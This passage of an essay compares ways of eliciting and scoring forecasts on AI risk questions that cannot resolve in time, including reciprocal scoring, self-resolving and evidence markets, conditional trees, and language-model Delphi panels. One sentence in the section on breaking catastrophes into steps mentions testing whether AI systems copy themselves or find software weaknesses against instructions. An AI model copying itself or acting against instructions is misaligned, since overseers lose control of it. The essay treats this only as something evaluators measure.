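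This was an easier test than an AI panel would face. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of much better forecasters, whom the organisers scored against real outcomes. Two equally skilled groups predicting each other would have no such link to the truth. The experiment also didn't measure calibration. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, but the researchers scored these by their squared distance from the truth, so a forecaster could improve the score just by giving a narrower range.

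A second study did have two teams predict each other. In August 2020, about two dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. One pandemic is too little to judge anyone's calibration, and the official 2020 count was near the forecasters' 75th percentile. But the study shows that two separate teams can agree closely while sharing a large error, and reciprocal scoring would still give them high scores.

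It would also have penalised the payments tester for her knowledge. Her own estimate is 20%, but she doubts that anyone in the other group knows about the shared supplier, so she expects its median to be about 8%. If the penalty is the squared difference in percentage points, she expects a penalty of 144 if she reports 20% and none if she reports 8%.

Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will rarely miss a useful fact. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person finding the fact changes the team's median only if that person convinces others. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

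For AI extinction, the organisers would largely determine the answer by choosing which group's estimate forecasters have to predict. Forecasters should say 0.38% if they are paid to match the XPT's superforecasters and 3% if they are paid to match its AI experts, whatever they believe themselves.

### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market replaces the other group with the market's own last trader. In the design that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose, traders take turns to report a probability after seeing all the earlier reports. The market has a small chance of closing after each one. If that chance is 1 in 20, it will average 20 reports. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else earns

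r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the previous trader's report, q is the trader's own, and r is the final one. The formula rewards people for moving the estimate towards where it ends up.

Suppose the market stands at 8% and the payments tester reports 20%. If the final report is also 20%, she earns 0.071. If later traders ignore her and the market ends at 8%, she loses 0.055. Her prospects are better than under reciprocal scoring, because later traders see her report and can infer that she knows something.

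Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each trader's best strategy if the others are honest too and the market runs long enough after each report. The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, start from the same beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent once the outcome is fixed. Repeating the previous report earns nothing, so the design doesn't reward lazy agreement.

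However, traders can still earn money from a shared mistake. Suppose the right answer is 20% and the market is already there, but most of the traders have read the same misleading article. One trader lowers the estimate to 8%, then others lower it to 2%, where the market closes. The first trader earns 0.12 for making the estimate worse. People who study AI risk share much of their evidence, and they clearly don't start from the same beliefs.

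Srinivasan and colleagues don't report an experiment and call testing the design the most important next step. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers using such markets to judge whether one claim is relevant to another, and warns that the last trader is "extremely powerful". Closing the market at a random point makes that power harder to exploit, but the last trader could still be wrong.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". In one experiment, players earned money depending on how their reports matched other people's. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. Players who received a flat fee were more honest. That game was unusually easy to exploit because people played it repeatedly and telling the truth took no effort. A more encouraging study found that scoring people against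 a combination of others' forecasts improved their estimates of unlikely events about as much as Brier scoring did.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market with evidence instead of the last trader's opinion. Traders submit evidence as well as bets, and the market closes once there is enough evidence. A random draw then picks the winning answer, weighted toward answers that more of the evidence supports. This suits the paper's main example, deciding which language model is better at a task, because each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. For a question about AI catastrophe, traders would mostly have arguments and analogies to submit, and counting those doesn't produce a probability.

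### How readers mistook a share of votes for a probability

LEAP uses panellists' future opinions as an outcome, and this has already caused confusion. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The organisers' first report and announcement presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

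A November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The organisers had corrected the wording by 2 December.

To see how much the difference matters, take two invented panellists who both answer 23%. If the organisers score answers by squared error, the best answer is the expected share of votes:

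- Someone who sees a 5% chance of rapid progress might expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to see it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.
- Someone who sees a 25% chance might expect shares of 80% and 4%. The expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%.

One of them thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the other does, but nobody could tell from their answers.

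The question would work better for something like a volcanic eruption. Nearly everyone would agree afterwards on whether it had happened, so the expected share of votes would be close to the probability. People disagree more about AI progress. The post's author thought even the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, but one of the report's authors replied that some people thought that scenario had already happened. When people differ this much about the present, a split vote in 2030 may not show how fast AI progressed.

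The report defends the question because a future vote gives organisers something to score. That is reasonable, but the organisers could also have asked each panellist for their own probability, which most readers want to know even though nobody can score it.

### Indicators that arrive by 2030

Organisers can instead ask about earlier events that should change people's estimates. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the world's population to below 5,000 by 2100, then named plausible events that would greatly change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.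 A conditional tree is a diagram of the possible answers, with a new estimate of the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

The most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would cause a serious loss of people's rights or control, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. This question scored 3.55% of the maximum, which is the value of learning the final answer itself. For comparison, the researchers scored ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites, and none scored above 0.28%. On average, the interview questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones.

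Suppose a forecaster who puts extinction at 3% thinks such an event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of the event is

0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 5.75%.

Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate of extinction:

- if the event happens, (0.03 × 0.30) / 0.0575 = 15.7%;
- if it doesn't, (0.03 × 0.70) / 0.9425 = 2.2%.

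The estimate would rise fivefold if the event happened, but there is a 94% chance that it won't happen before 2030, in which case the estimate would fall by less than a percentage point.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure an indicator's value by how much uncertainty it should remove:

H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀).

Here p is the present estimate, q is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates if it happens and if it doesn't. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a probability of 50%. In the example, the indicator is expected to remove 0.013 of an initial 0.194, or about 7%. Even an event that would raise the estimate fivefold is expected to leave most of the uncertainty, because it probably won't happen.

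The size of the change also depends on the 30% and the 5%, which are guesses that nobody can check. If the event really has a 15% chance in a world that avoids extinction, rather than 5%, seeing it happen should raise the estimate only to 5.8%. If that chance is 1.5%, the estimate should rise to 38%. An indicator therefore replaces one uncheckable probability with others, although people may find the new ones easier to discuss.

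Indicators may not bring the two sides together either. A forecaster who starts at 0.38% and accepts the same 30% and 5% should rise to 2.2% after the event. The other forecaster would be at 15.7%, still about seven times higher.

The two biorisk panels suggest that people also may not change their minds as they predicted. Organisers can at least have forecasters write down now how they plan to change their forecasts, then compare those plans with what they do in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question alongside four of the best indicators, so a larger group could take part.

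Dai and colleagues tested how well language models could find indicators that changed real market prices. They gave eight models 293 Polymarket questions and asked for one indicator per question that would resolve within a 30-day window. They then compared the average market price in the day before each indicator resolved with the price in the day after. Three of the strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random, and the weaker ones did no better than chance. Since more capable models did better, newer ones may find more useful indicators. Prices in the test also moved far more often than they would for a question about 2100.

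### Breaking a disaster into steps

Some of the steps towards an unprecedented disaster may be ordinary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models that break cyberattacks into such steps. A Delphi panel estimates the steps in general terms, and the models combine its estimates into an overall risk.

The payments tester could defend her 20% the same way. The estimates in the table are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

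| Step within five years | Estimate | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attacks the banks' shared supplier | 80% | Police and insurers' records |
| It gets into the supplier's network | 70% | Authorised test break-ins |
| Its software disables card payments | 60% | Trials on a copy of the system |
| Payments stay down for at least a day | 60% | Recovery drills and past outages |

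The four estimates multiply to 20%. A panellist who disagrees now has to say which step is wrong, and the organisers may be able to test that step. Small errors in the same direction compound into a large one when multiplied. Someone whose estimates are all a fifth too low gets 8%, the panel's first-round median. If two of the estimates are a fifth too low and the other two a quarter too high, the errors cancel exactly. The result is therefore most reliable when errors in different steps have different causes, unlike those from a general belief that AI is overrated, which would lower every estimate.

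Estimating steps separately can also miss the connections between them. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each of four steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, which gives about a 6% chance of completing all four when multiplied together. But a skilled group completes all four about 66% of the time and an unskilled group almost never does, so the true average is about 33%. The panel would underestimate the risk about fivefold even though its figure for each step, taken alone, was right. To avoid this, organisers have to ask about each step on the assumption that the same group has already completed the earlier ones.

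Catastrophes have fewer steps that researchers can test. They can test whether an AI system can copy itself or find weaknesses in software, and partly test whether it tries to do so against instructions, but they can't test whether governments would regain control afterwards. If the testable steps together had a 10% chance and estimates of the last step ran from 1% to 50%, the overall risk would range from 0.1% to 5%. Better tests of the earlier steps wouldn't narrow that fiftyfold range.

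Breaking a catastrophe into steps is still useful because it shows which parts of an estimate have evidence behind them. It partly answers the sceptics' objection that nobody has a theory for calculating the risk, but only for steps that researchers can test.

### Language models as panellists

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human panellists with language models. Their panels' estimates correlated with actual benchmark results at 0.87 to 0.95, which is good evidence of discrimination but not of calibration.

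Suppose the true success rates on five sets of tasks are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, and a panel estimates 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every estimate is ten times too high. Multiplying all the estimates by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the correlation, so it can't reveal this kind of error. Even after the best straight-line correction, a correlation of 0.87 leaves a typical error about half as large as the spread of the results (√(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49).

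Researchers can find that correction for benchmark results by comparing past estimates with past scores. Catastrophes have no past scores, so a panel of language models could rank the risks correctly and still overstate all of them tenfold. Adding more models would do little to reveal the error, because they would probably share it, like Kauk's 241 models.

Alexander says that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. On Dai and colleagues' Polymarket questions, however, the median market price had a Brier score of 0.116, which is better than the 0.195 of their best model. But those models are no longer the strongest, and the benchmark gave them up to ten news articles and no web search, whereas traders could look up anything.

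Tests can also make AI forecasters look better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into a test, and that a good benchmark score may not carry over to other questions. The safest test is to record forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them afterward. Like humans, even the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so their general record doesn't establish how much to trust their forecasts about AI.

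For now, language models may be most useful for preparing a human panel. Organisers could run the same panel of models hundreds of times, changing only the wording or the feedback, to find questions that are easy to misread. A question that confuses the models won't necessarily confuse people, but these trial runs cost little money, and human experts may give a panel only a few hours.

### Choosing a method

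The best method depends mainly on how soon the outcome will be known. For a benchmark score due next year, organisers can weight forecasters by their track records and soon learn whether this helped. For a question that takes ten years to resolve, track records are less useful, and tying up traders' money for that long distorts prediction-market prices. For a catastrophe, paying forecasters to agree with one another could discourage the only one who knows something important from speaking up, so a flat fee is safer.

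Conditional forecasts about a licensing law can mislead in the same way as conditional contracts, because worsening attacks may cause the law to pass. Karger and colleagues avoided this in their COVID-19 study by telling forecasters to assume that each policy began immediately and that nothing else changed. Forecasts made this way estimate the policy's effect, but nobody can check them for a policy that no government adopts.

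Whatever method they use, organisers should publish the first-round answers, because Dalkey found that the spread of those answers is a better guide to error than the spread after feedback. Readers also need to see how the estimates changed in each round and what reasons panellists gave, or they can't tell whether the changes came from new evidence or herding.

| Question | Suggested method | Reason | What to report |
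|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves within two years, such as a benchmark score | A poll of people with good records on AI questions, who update with the news. Use a busy prediction market as a second estimate. | Outcomes arrive soon enough to correct the weights. | Scores on resolved questions, beside those of simple trend and no-change rules; first-round spread; later changes and reasons |
| Resolves by 2035, such as AI's share of working hours | Domain experts and proven forecasters give ranges, then see new facts and reasons once. Spread seed questions over several years and subjects. | Short records are only a partial guide, and most of the gain from feedback comes in one revision. | First-round spread and individual ranges; change after feedback; reasons; scores on earlier questions |
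| Conditional, such as the effect of a licensing law | Ask for estimates with and without an immediate change. Score ordinary conditional forecasts if their condition occurs. Try reciprocal scoring on the rest only as an experiment. | Only one of the two futures can happen, and separate teams may share an error. | First-round spread of both estimates and the difference; changes by round; reasons; scores for conditions that occurred |
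| Catastrophe that can't resolve in time | Separate panels of domain experts and superforecasters, on a flat fee, exchange reasons. Add indicators and a breakdown into steps. | No method can test the final probability, and the choice of panellists can change it more than the rounds do. | Each group's first-round spread; who moved in each round and why; planned responses to indicators; scores on resolvable questions, kept separate from the catastrophe estimate |
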